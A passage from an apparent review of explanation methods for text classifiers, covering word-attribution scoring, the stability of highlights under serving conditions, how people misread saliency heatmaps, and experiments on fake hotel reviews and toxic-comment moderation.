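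Subtraction is exact only if removing the word leaves every other score unchanged, as in a simple classifier that scores each word independently, or if the word's score is itself a leave-one-out attribution in log-odds, in which case the software has already done the extra runs. Testing only the highest-scoring words saves time but would probably miss words like "copy". With two labels, the full procedure takes 22 passes through the model for a ten-word listing, including two for the original verdict.

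Replacing a word provides a second test. If replacing "Counterfeiters" with "Competitors" also changes the verdict, the effect of deleting the word is less likely to come from the broken grammar that deletion leaves. Some replacements add evidence of their own, so trying several helps.

### Negation, phrases and repeated evidence

"Replica" has the second-highest score in the listing, but the seller wrote "Not a replica". Highlighting "replica" alone could mislead a hurried reviewer, as highlighting "lacks" could in the favourable film review.

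The score of "Not" is just −0.3, so most selection rules would leave it out. Its real effect is larger, since deleting it raises the log-odds from 0.4 to 2.0. The software can detect such combinations by deleting the words separately and together:

interaction = s(full text) − s(without i) − s(without j) + s(without both)

Here s is the log-odds and i and j are the two words. If deleting both "Not" and "replica" gives log-odds of 0.7, the interaction is 0.4 − 2.0 − 0.4 + 0.7 = −1.3. An interaction of zero means the words act independently. A large interaction is a good reason to mark the two words as one phrase. Ten words make 45 pairs, so it takes less computation to test only pairs in the same phrase, or to extend a highlight to any negation that governs the marked word.

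Leave-one-out can miss repeated evidence, as the stroke example showed. If the listing also had "replica" in its title, the software could delete both occurrences at once, but that doesn't help when the evidence is repeated in different words.

Working in log-odds instead of probabilities helps a little. In tests with planted rules, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found that when probabilities were close to 0 or 1, Shapley estimates based on log-odds were better at finding cues that were each enough to produce the verdict. They were worse at finding cues that counted only in combination, and they had no consistent advantage on ordinary text.

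Even with perfect scores, the designer has to decide whether to mark all the evidence or just enough to justify the classification. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, argue that moderators need all of it. If a comment contains three insults and the interface marks one, the moderator may underestimate how bad the comment is. Showing the same highlight to the commenter implies that the other two insults were acceptable. In their test data, 29% of the comments with personal attacks had more than one.

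Carton and colleagues built a classifier that marks words and bases its prediction only on them. To make the marks complete, they added a second classifier that receives only the unmarked words and is trained to detect an attack from them. Training penalises the marks if the second classifier succeeds. They trained the system on about 100,000 Wikipedia comments and compared its marks with students' highlights of the attacks in 1,089 other comments.

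| Version | Share of people's marked words found | Share of the system's marks that people shared |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 38% |
| With an empty highlight meaning "no attack" | 49% | 48% |
| With the second classifier as well | 58% | 48% |

The second classifier found more of the attacking words without increasing the share of unwanted marks. Carton and colleagues improved the results in the last column with a simpler change, setting the system's default so that a comment with no marks counted as harmless. The system then no longer had to mark something in every comment. Most of the students had still left about half of the system's marked words unmarked, though some of these differences were matters of taste, such as whether to include an article.

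Complete highlights seem the better choice when a moderator has to judge how serious a comment is or explain its removal. One or two borderline words are more useful when the moderator is deciding whether to reverse a close verdict, because they direct attention to what the decision depends on. Carton and colleagues did not test either kind on moderators. They warn that highlights give a model another way to be wrong and may make people overconfident in it.

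### Highlights that change when the text does not

A reviewer who opens the same listing twice should see the same marks, but may not. Zafar and colleagues trained BERT twice on film reviews, changing only the random starting values, and compared the top quarter of words for each review. The two sets were never identical. The top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of reviews, partly because a review has far fewer sentences than words. But on Wikipedia articles, words were more stable than sentences. Shapley estimates also vary between runs of a single model, because the software samples different partial texts each time.

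The server can cause changes too. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, published in October 2026, Kasa and colleagues trained 180 small classifiers and varied only the conditions under which they ran. The largest effect came from padding, the blank tokens a server adds to make all the texts in a batch the same length. Padding on the left moved every real token to a later position in the GPT-2 classifiers, which treat a token differently depending on its position. Changing the amount of padding changed these classifiers' labels in about one in five comparisons, including some where the model had been confident. It changed no labels for BERT, which was padded on the right, or for a newer model, Qwen3, which handles positions differently.

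The other effects came from rounding, which changes labels only in near-ties. At full numerical precision, changing the number of texts in a batch altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons. At reduced precision, the same change shifted one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Moving a classifier from full precision on a graphics processor to 8-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor changed about 0.3% of labels for discriminative classifiers, 2% for pseudo-generative ones and 5.6% for fully generative ones. Rounding affects fully generative classifiers most because they add up a score for every token, so small errors can accumulate as texts get longer.

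Kasa and colleagues also prove how far a label's probability must move before the predicted label can change. With two labels, it must move by at least half the gap between their probabilities. The listing has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so a shift of 0.10 would tie them.

The researchers did not compute word scores, so applying their findings to highlights is an inference. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two runs. If serving conditions can shift the log-odds of each run by up to 0.2 in either direction, the score can be off by 0.4, which is as large as the listing's entire log-odds. The procedure itself can introduce such errors, since the software might score the original listing alone and then send the ten shortened versions as a padded batch. A word could then look borderline because the padding changed, even though removing the word made no difference.

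The remedy is to score the full text and all its shortened versions together, with the same padding and precision, and to use a model whose treatment of positions doesn't depend on padding. The software can also score the unaltered text under several serving conditions to measure how much its log-odds change. Doing this only for close verdicts would limit the extra computation. In one of Kasa and colleagues' tests, recomputing the closest 22% of predictions caught all 44 labels that had changed.

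A word should then count as borderline only if removing it takes the log-odds past zero by more than the drift. With a drift of 0.2, "Counterfeiters" would keep its mark because removing it gives log-odds of −0.9, but "copy" would lose its mark because removing it gives only −0.1. If the drift is larger than 0.4, the verdict on the listing could change even if no word is removed. Telling the reviewer that the two labels are nearly tied would then be more accurate than marking any word as decisive.

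## How people read highlighted words

Even well-chosen, stable highlights can mislead if people misread them. Many interfaces show word scores as a heatmap, in which a deeper colour means a word counted for more. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested the designer's assumption that two words in the same shade will look equally important. They found that readers also respond to things unrelated to the score, such as the length of the word.

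### Rating words with random colours

The researchers showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words in various shades of red. The colours supposedly explained how a model had judged whether the sentence was positive or negative. For each sentence, participants rated how important one randomly chosen word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers analysed 7,442 of the 7,500 ratings, excluding ratings of very long words and very slow answers.

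In fact, the software had chosen the colours at random, with a new set for each participant. With real scores, a high rating for "terrible" would be hard to interpret, because a sentiment model probably scores that word highly. Random colours make "terrible" pale as often as "the", so if people rate "terrible" higher when both words have the same shade, the difference comes from the reader.

To separate the factors, the researchers fitted a statistical model that adds up one curve for each:

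hidden score = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

The data determine the shape of each curve, so an effect can rise and then fall. The participant term accounts for people who rate everything high. Cut-off points turn the hidden score into a rating. In this study, scores from 1.31 to 3.29 corresponded to a rating of 3, and scores from 3.29 to 5.15 to a rating of 4. A word with a score of 3.1 would therefore get a 3, and a longer word in the same shade that scored 0.3 higher would get a 4. The method tests only whether something other than colour shifts the ratings, so it doesn't require a correct rating for any word.

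Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. Five other factors also had an effect, including word length. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured box, and then fell for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also rose slowly during the session and had not levelled off by the 150th sentence.

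The other two factors were a word's sentiment and the shades of the other words in the sentence. People rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral ones, which suggests that they mixed their own view of what mattered with what the highlights showed. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. People also compared words within a sentence, so a word of the same shade seemed less important next to darker ones. Another participant gave "Best" a 2 because the other words were darker.

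Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, random colours and a model that was supposedly checking facts. In a third study, 60 new participants rated words in English reviews, which were coloured using integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. The table shows which factors had a significant effect with ordinary colouring.

| Factor | Direction | English, random | German, random | English, real scores |
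|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Higher for longer words, up to a point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place in the session | Higher later on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour rank in the sentence | Higher for the deepest colours | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emotional strength | Higher for emotional words | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Capital letters | Higher for capitalised words | No | Yes | No |

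In the German study, a word in all capitals scored 1.91 higher on the hidden scale than a lower-case word, or roughly one point on the seven-point scale. This estimate is very uncertain (standard error 0.96). An initial capital added only 0.41. Grammatical role also mattered. Numbers and time expressions such as "today" received high ratings, perhaps because people expect them to matter in fact-checking.

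The third study has only 3,000 ratings for ordinary colouring, so it may have missed some effects. In all three studies, members of the public rated single words. The studies don't show whether a moderator who misjudges a word's importance would then make a wrong decision.

### The colour of the word next door

The colour of "New" might change how important "York" looks in the phrase "headquartered in New York since". Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 sentences from Wikipedia and the same seven-point question. In their first experiment, they used random colours and analysed responses from 64 participants. Their second experiment used SHAP scores from a real model and had 36 participants.

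The researchers added the colour difference between a word and each of its neighbours to the statistical model. They treated neighbours in the same phrase separately from other neighbours. Two words counted as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and often occurred together, like "ice hockey".

When colours were random, a word's importance rating moved towards the colour of the word to its left if both were in the same phrase, at least when the rated word had a medium shade. For example, a deep red "New" would make "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a deep red one made the word seem less important. *Truth or Square* (2020) explains that a colour can look lighter or darker depending on the colours around it, so this contrast may be partly visual. But that doesn't explain why it matters whether the words form a phrase.

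The table gives the F statistic for each effect, with the p-value in brackets. The F statistic is larger when the evidence for an effect is clearer, but it does not measure how many points the effect adds to a rating, which the researchers did not report.

| Factor | Random colours | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the rated word | 580.89 (<0.0001) | 18.85 (<0.0001) |
| Word length | 16.44 (<0.0001) | 4.43 (<0.0001) |
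| Left neighbour, same phrase | 0.51 (0.038) | 0.00 (0.49) |
| Left neighbour, other | 1.50 (0.002) | 0.00 (0.37) |
| Right neighbour, same phrase | 0.00 (0.578) | 1.09 (0.01) |
| Right neighbour, other | 0.47 (0.049) | 0.20 (0.06) |

The evidence for neighbour effects is much weaker than for word length, and no neighbour effect was significant in both experiments. With SHAP scores, only a right neighbour in the same phrase affected ratings. It moved ratings towards its own colour for pale words and away from it for words in a medium shade. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. Neighbours probably affect how people read a highlight, but the direction of the effect is too inconsistent for a designer to correct for it.

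The effect of word length on ratings is more dependable, since it appeared in all five experiments in the two papers, although the same researchers wrote both.

### Bars and corrected colours

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colouring, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected colours.

The bars appeared in a strip separate from the text, and a word's length did not affect its bar. The top and bottom of the strip gave readers fixed reference points for the highest and lowest scores.

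The colour correction used the statistical model from the first study to predict how important each word would seem:

bias = predicted importance in this sentence − predicted importance of the same colour in a reference context

The software made a word's colour slightly paler if the bias was positive and slightly deeper if it was negative. It went through the sentence many times, because changing one word's colour changes the rank of the others. In one sentence, it made "thanks" paler and the words around it deeper.

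The next table shows which factors still significantly affected ratings under each display.

| Factor | Ordinary colour | Bars | Corrected colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rank in the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place in the session | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Sentence length | No | No | Yes |
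| Emotional strength | No | No | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | No | Yes |

Bars removed the effect of word length, the most consistent distortion in these experiments. They did not remove the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected fixed reference points to do so.

Ratings did not drift significantly during the session in this study even with ordinary colouring, so there was little drift to correct, although Schuff and colleagues count the correction as a success because ratings no longer drifted. The correction also left a different word-length effect in place, and it was the only display with significant effects of sentence length, emotional strength and capitals. One possible reason is the reference context, a word of nearly 25 letters in a four-word sentence. The researchers had excluded words of 20 or more letters when they fitted the model, so its predictions for this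 context were extrapolations. On this evidence, a designer should not use the correction.

People may dislike bars under words. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 200 research articles each by type of study. The interface showed attention weights as background colour, text brightness or bars under the words, or not at all. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, bars averaged between 1.6 and 1.8 depending on the type of article, while the other two displays mostly scored between 2.0 and 2.6. Frustration, on a scale where higher is worse, averaged 49 with bars, 30 with background colour and 28 without highlights. The experts found none of the highlights very helpful, perhaps because attention weights are a poor way to score words. With only five participants, the study is weak evidence against bars, but it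 is a reason to test them with reviewers before adopting them.

### Long words may get too much emphasis twice

The effect of word length could combine with the way software calculates word scores, although this is an inference that none of these experiments tested. Adding up subword scores can favour long words because they tend to have more pieces. Long words also cover more of the screen with colour when highlighted.

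In the sales listing, "Counterfeiters" has a summed score of 1.5 and "replica" has 0.7. If colour strength is proportional to the score, the colour on "Counterfeiters" is 2.1 times as strong. The word is also twice as long (14 letters against 7), so it has about 4.3 times as much total colour. A reader who responds to the amount of colour would overestimate the difference between the two words' scores.

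The overestimate may be smaller than calculated, since English ratings peaked at about eight letters. Double emphasis seems most likely for medium-length words that the tokeniser splits, such as misspellings and brand names. The sum is still the right score when the pieces are parts of a total, so the display should change instead. Giving every word a mark of the same size would remove the extra area without changing the score. The interface could also show the exact value when the reviewer hovers over a word, as in the design described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026).

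### Words, phrases or sentences

Highlighting longer stretches of text would avoid some of these problems, because the reader would have fewer separate colours to interpret. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) proposes highlighting phrases, on the hypothesis that people read "for many years" more naturally as one unit than as three words.

Zafar and colleagues also recorded how long people took in their survey, in which sentence highlights had a small and statistically uncertain advantage in accuracy. On the Wikipedia articles, participants took an average of 3,134 seconds with highlighted words, 2,047 with highlighted sentences and 2,292 with no highlights. On the film reviews, the three averages were within 30 seconds of each other. Scattered words may therefore slow people down on harder tasks, but times varied widely between participants and the researchers reported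 no significance test for the times. They also did not ask participants which kind of highlight they preferred.

Some evidence can't be found in any single word or sentence. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews for *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. The interviewees looked for cues such as contradictions, excessive detail and a lack of balance between good and bad points. One fake review described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. A written explanation could point out this contradiction, but word highlights could only colour "daughter" and "son", and the reader would have to work out why.

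In a survey of 166 people, written explanations had advantages over word highlights on measures such as understandability and satisfaction. However, the language model that wrote the explanations was prompted to make its own classification of the review, so its reasons may have differed from those of the classifier behind the highlights. The comparison therefore favours explanations that people find plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

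### What people mark and what models mark

When people choose the words themselves, they mark fewer, longer passages than attribution methods do. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 French speakers to classify excerpts from Belgian newspapers as news or opinion and highlight the evidence in three colours. They also trained 100 copies of a French language model on the same task, changing only the random seed, and used relevance propagation to score the words. They compared the results on ten excerpts.

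People marked whole phrases and left most of the text blank. The models' scores were scattered over many separate words, and most of the scores were low. People's choices of the most important words overlapped more than the models' did, but the models' explanations were more alike across all the words.

People and models also emphasised different words. In one news excerpt, people marked sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "commente" ("comments"). In an opinion excerpt, people marked loaded verbs such as "gausser" ("mock"), while the models gave more weight to connectives such as "toutefois" ("however") and to the beginnings and ends of sentences. These differences may not hold for other tasks, and the ten excerpts were easy ones that an initial group of 26 students had all agreed on.

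Bogaert and colleagues then sorted the models' scores into the same colour categories that people had used, in the same proportions. This brought agreement among the models closer to agreement among people, though the researchers warn that grouping scores into a few categories can artificially raise measures of agreement. The coloured texts looked almost the same. Showing only the words in the top category changed their appearance more, leaving sparser highlights that looked more like a person's.

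Fewer highlights are easier to read, but a designer who removes some because no person would have chosen them may hide what the reviewer needs to know. For example, if a model classifies an article as news mainly because it contains quotation marks, highlighting them looks odd, which could alert the reviewer that the classification rests on a weak reason.

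## Fake hotel reviews: highlights with and without the verdict

Fake hotel reviews are a useful test of whether highlights improve decisions because people judging them without help do about as well as chance, so any large gain in accuracy has to come from the aid. In the best-known experiment, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), some people saw highlights, some saw the classifier's verdict and some saw both.

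The reviews came from a public collection of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the other half by imagining a stay. Lai and Tan trained a classifier on 80% of the collection and used the remaining 320 reviews in the experiment. In each condition, 80 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled 20 reviews each as genuine or deceptive, which gave five decisions per review. The workers first saw three practice reviews with the correct answers, and earned a bonus for every correct decision.

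### A classifier that only adds up words

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, not a language model. It gave each word a fixed weight, added up the weights of the words in a review, and used the sign of the total to choose the label. It labeled 87% of the test reviews correctly.

This classifier scores each word independently, so its weights show exactly how much each word contributes to the prediction, whereas a language model's attributions have to be approximated. "Chicago" also counts towards the same label in every review, while its effect in a language model can depend on the words around it.

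The experiment therefore can't show how informative a language model's highlights would be. Its findings about how people respond to highlights and verdicts should still apply to language models, since a worker who sees ten blue words in a review can't tell what kind of model chose them. How following a model affects accuracy also depends only on how often the model is right and which verdicts people follow.

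### Accuracy in each condition

| What workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review with highlighted words | slightly above 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews with their labels | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87.0% |

The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights, either all in one colour or as a heatmap in shades of blue. The colours did not show which label a word supported, because that would have hinted at the verdict. Both versions gave a small but statistically significant gain over showing the review alone, and the difference between them could easily have been due to chance.

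Even this small gain may have come from the practice reviews. One of them was deceptive and had many highlighted uses of "my", and a worker reported looking for the same pattern later. Without such an example, a worker who sees a blue "my" can tell that the word matters but not whether it suggests a deceptive or a genuine review.

Adding a heatmap to the verdict raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, far more than highlights did on their own. The highlighted words may have helped workers judge the verdict, or workers may have followed the verdict more often.

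### Real and random heatmaps

To separate these possibilities, Lai and Tan gave another group a heatmap that highlighted the same number of words, chosen at random. Workers followed the verdict 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. The difference is statistically significant, so the choice of words had some effect. But random heatmaps also made workers follow the verdict significantly more often than they did with no heatmap.

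A rough estimate from the accuracy figures suggests that more than half of the increase was a placebo effect. Workers who saw only the verdict were 61.9% accurate, which implies that they followed it about 66% of the time if they could not tell when it was wrong. On that assumption, real heatmaps raised the rate by 13 points, and random marks would account for about 7 of them.

### Following a model that is usually right

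Suppose workers follow a share f of the verdicts, and are equally likely to follow right and wrong ones. They are correct when they follow a right verdict or reject a wrong one:

accuracy = 0.87 × f + 0.13 × (1 − f) = 0.13 + 0.74 × f

| Share of verdicts followed | Accuracy if workers can't spot errors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 73.4% (random heatmap) | 67.3% |
| 78.7% (real heatmap) | 71.2% |
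| 100% | 87.0% |

Each percentage-point increase in how often workers follow the classifier adds about three quarters of a point to their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about hotel reviews. Workers shown real heatmaps reached 72.5% accuracy, only 1.3 points more than indiscriminate following would have produced.

Better judgement about which verdicts to reject could have made a much larger difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that the share of verdicts people follow determines only a range for their accuracy. Workers who follow 78.7% of this classifier's verdicts can score anywhere from 65.7%, if every verdict they reject is right, to 91.7%, if they reject all the wrong ones. The workers' actual accuracy was much closer to the lower figure.

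### Could workers spot the classifier's errors?

In all five conditions that included a verdict and no false claims about accuracy, workers followed correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones. The difference was statistically significant in only two, the conditions with the accuracy statement and the random heatmap. It was not significant with real heatmaps, so there is little evidence that the highlighted words helped workers notice incorrect verdicts.

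Workers with real heatmaps accepted wrong verdicts almost as often as right ones. Their published averages were 72.5% for accuracy and 78.7% for following the verdict, so they must have accepted about 79% of right verdicts and 74% of wrong ones. In 100 reviews, they would accept 69 of the 87 right verdicts and reject 3 or 4 of the 13 wrong ones.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data by comparing the workers with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of both human and model judgements. They separated two kinds of loss, one from following the model too much or too little and the other from following it on the wrong reviews. The first was similar with heatmaps and with the accuracy statement, but the second was smaller with the statement. They suggest that the statement helped people work out when to trust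 the classifier. How it did so is unclear, since the same sentence appeared with every review and could not point to a particular mistake.

The reanalysis also shows that always accepting the classifier's verdict beat every group of workers, and that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from adding human judgement. Because the classifier was so much better than the workers, the task can't show whether highlights help people and a model do better together than the model does alone. A site that cared only about accuracy on these reviews would do best to use the classifier alone. Highlights matter more where people have information the model lacks, or where someone has to take responsibility for the decision.

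### True and false statements of accuracy

Stating an accuracy also made workers follow the classifier more often, almost regardless of the number. In further conditions, Lai and Tan kept the verdicts the same but falsely described the classifier as 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Workers followed it slightly less often as the stated accuracy fell, but even those told it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, followed it more often than workers who saw no number.

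When the statement added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", participants followed the verdict about 10% less, which was not significantly different from how much they followed it when it was shown alone. People don't always ignore accuracy figures, however. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, participants who learned their AI adviser's accuracy relied on it less and so avoided some losses.

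### Teaching people what the words mean

A follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), tested whether people use highlights better after a tutorial. The word "Chicago" counts towards "deceptive" because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it, a reason few readers would guess from the highlight alone.

The follow-up used the same collection of reviews in three experiments, each with 480 workers divided equally among six conditions. The first experiment tested five tutorials, with no help during the task. Some tutorials gave guidelines, for example that deceptive reviews use more superlatives and genuine ones say more about space and location. Others had ten practice reviews with coloured words, and one combined guidelines with practice reviews. Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%. Every tutorial group did better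 than the untrained group, but the difference was significant for only two tutorials.

In the second experiment, all participants took the combined tutorial and then labelled new reviews with different amounts of help. Unsigned highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over the review alone. Signed highlights, which showed words that suggest a genuine review in green and words that suggest a deceptive one in red, raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the verdict, the guidelines and a statement of the classifier's accuracy brought no significant further gain.

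Lai and colleagues conclude that the tutorial's main benefit is that it lets people do about as well with signed highlights as with an explicit verdict, which leaves more of the decision to them. But signed highlights from a linear classifier come close to being a verdict. In one practice review, seven of the ten marked words were red ("ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my" and "will") and three were green ("on", "that" and "very"), so a participant could answer "deceptive" just by seeing more red than green. If the colours usually match the classifier's verdict, following them blindly about 78% of the time would produce 70% accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether participants weighed the evidence or read the verdict from the colours.

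There are some signs that participants did more than count. In the conditions with a verdict, they followed correct verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones. Of the 320 people who had signed highlights, with or without further help, 26 beat the classifier on their own set of reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. With only 20 reviews per person, some would have done so by chance.

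The third experiment, the most relevant to language models, compared highlights from the linear classifier with highlights from BERT, which was more accurate on the test reviews (90.9% against 86.3%). Participants did best with the linear classifier's highlights, less well with signed highlights that LIME produced for BERT, and worst with BERT's attention weights, which are unsigned. Training helped in every case. A more accurate model can therefore produce less useful highlights, perhaps because people find it easier to learn the meaning of a word that counts the same way in every review.

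### Written explanations: what people prefer

In the survey Naveed and colleagues published in October 2026, 166 participants each saw six product reviews with a written explanation and word highlights side by side. They rated which was better on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
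| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants strongly preferred written explanations, but the six rows of the table overlap. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, and trust and help with the decision were nearly as closely linked. Participants seem to have expressed one overall opinion in several ratings, with only mental effort clearly separate.

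None of the ratings measures accuracy. "Help with the decision" records whether participants felt that an explanation helped, and they never had to classify a review themselves. The language model that wrote the explanations had also classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive argument for a wrong verdict. The study therefore can't show whether written explanations increase over-reliance.

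A correct verdict can come with a poor reason. One review, supposedly of an e-book, was a rambling story that repeated "They are in the bar". The written explanation correctly labeled it fake, but one of the reasons in it was that the review did not mention a Kindle's screen or battery life, which are features of an e-reader, not of a book. A participant could find this explanation clear and convincing without noticing the mistake.

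Other studies also found a gap between opinions and behaviour. In the 2020 follow-up, 90% of participants who took the combined tutorial called it useful, but it did not significantly improve accuracy on its own. Sun found only a moderate correlation (0.43) between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people who felt more connected to the AI (a measure that included trust) were somewhat more accurate but also somewhat more likely to over-rely on it.

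### Written explanations: what people decide

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) did measure decisions, using the same collection of hotel reviews as Lai and Tan. Their 302 participants labelled each of 24 reviews, then saw a linear classifier's verdict and could change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

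The researchers chose reviews so that half of the verdicts were wrong. People who can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones therefore gain no accuracy by following them more often, since they accept about as many wrong verdicts as right ones. In the 2019 experiment, following verdicts more often raised accuracy even for people who couldn't tell the difference.

People were significantly more accurate with written explanations than with highlights or the verdict alone, though Haduong and Smith call the improvement marginal. The explanations must have helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. This is surprising, because ChatGPT was told the verdict and could have argued for it either way. Perhaps its arguments for wrong verdicts were weaker, but the researchers did not test this.

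After seeing a correct verdict, participants who also saw highlights were less likely to correct a wrong answer than those who saw the verdict alone. The researchers suspect that odd highlights, such as marking "is" as a sign of a genuine review, reduced trust in correct verdicts. An earlier experiment with a similar interface found the opposite effect, so the effect of highlights remains uncertain.

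A 30-second limit slightly reduced accuracy. The harm was clearest among people with written explanations, who became significantly worse both at accepting the verdict when it corrected their mistakes and at keeping their right answers when it was wrong. Participants took only about 20 seconds per review under the limit, which suggests they rushed more than they needed to. Moderators with long queues may also rush.

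Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people follow AI predictions more often, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and accuracy barely changed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that written explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones on questions from a law school admission test. On another task, an explanation raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

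### Fewer marks, with reasons

A few participants in the study by Naveed and colleagues liked being able to take in highlights at a glance, and some found the written explanations long or repetitive. The participants' main complaint about the highlights was that too many words were coloured for no apparent reason. They asked for fewer, better-chosen highlights and for short notes explaining why each highlighted word mattered. Several suggested combining a brief written explanation with a few highlights.

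These requests match the interviews in the 2020 follow-up, where Lai and colleagues spoke to 16 students who had tried the tutorials. All 12 who had studied examples with coloured words were confused about why those words mattered, and 7 of them resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. A note beside "Chicago" could explain why the word suggests an invented stay, and the reviewer could then check whether the review also mentions a particular street or the view from the room.

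## Hateful and toxic posts: highlights for content moderators

Moderators who review possibly hateful posts can mistakenly remove a harmless post (a false positive) or leave up a hateful one (a false negative). Carton, Mei and Resnick found in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020) that highlights can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

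### Highlights from an unreliable classifier

The researchers used 96 comments from discussions between Wikipedia editors. They first asked 54 crowdworkers about each comment to find out what share of people considered it toxic. Another 480 crowdworkers then read 48 comments each and guessed whether that share was under 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75% or over 75%. They earned a bonus for every correct guess.

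The predictions and highlights came from the word-marking classifier that Carton and colleagues built in 2018. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong, so it was right on only 37.5% of the comments used. Unlike the workers in the hotel review experiment, the participants did better than the classifier, so highlights could help only by showing them which predictions to reject.

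| What people saw | Correct | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Classifier alone | 37.5% | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

Carton and colleagues call the errors in the third and fourth columns false negatives and false positives. These two rates and the accuracy add up to 100%, so the error rates appear to count every guess that was too low or too high, including a guess of "over 50%" when the answer was "over 75%". They therefore don't show how many toxic comments a moderator would leave up.

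Highlights on their own significantly increased the guesses that were too low and reduced those that were too high. Accuracy fell, but the drop could easily be due to chance. When people could already see the prediction, adding highlights had no significant effect on either kind of error. It saved about two seconds per comment, which cancelled the extra time people had spent comparing the prediction with their own view.

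The researchers think people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere in the comment. They also suggest that the hard part was judging how other people would react to the offensive words, not finding them, and that highlights don't help with this judgment.

Comments with no highlights may have contributed too. The classifier highlights little or nothing in a comment it rates as harmless, and it rated about half of the comments that way. With highlights, people tended to question "toxic" predictions more and "non-toxic" ones less. The classifier mostly erred by underestimating toxicity, so anyone who took a lack of highlights to mean a comment was harmless would have made the same errors.

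The experiment also compared complete highlights with two simpler kinds, one marking only the most toxic passage and the other marking individual words regardless of context. The researchers found no significant difference among the three. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because many of the comments had few or no marks in any version.

### Accuracy, speed and distress

Moderators read hateful posts all day, so highlights might be worthwhile if they made the work less distressing, even without improving accuracy. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* with 283 crowdworkers, about half of them Asian. Each person judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech related to COVID-19, of which only six were hateful.

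One group saw only the tweet and the classifier's verdict. Another also saw words highlighted by LIME. A third saw a counterfactual, a version of the tweet edited slightly so that the classifier no longer flagged it, for example by replacing "chinese virus" with "corona virus". The researchers wrote the counterfactuals by hand because language models had produced poor ones.

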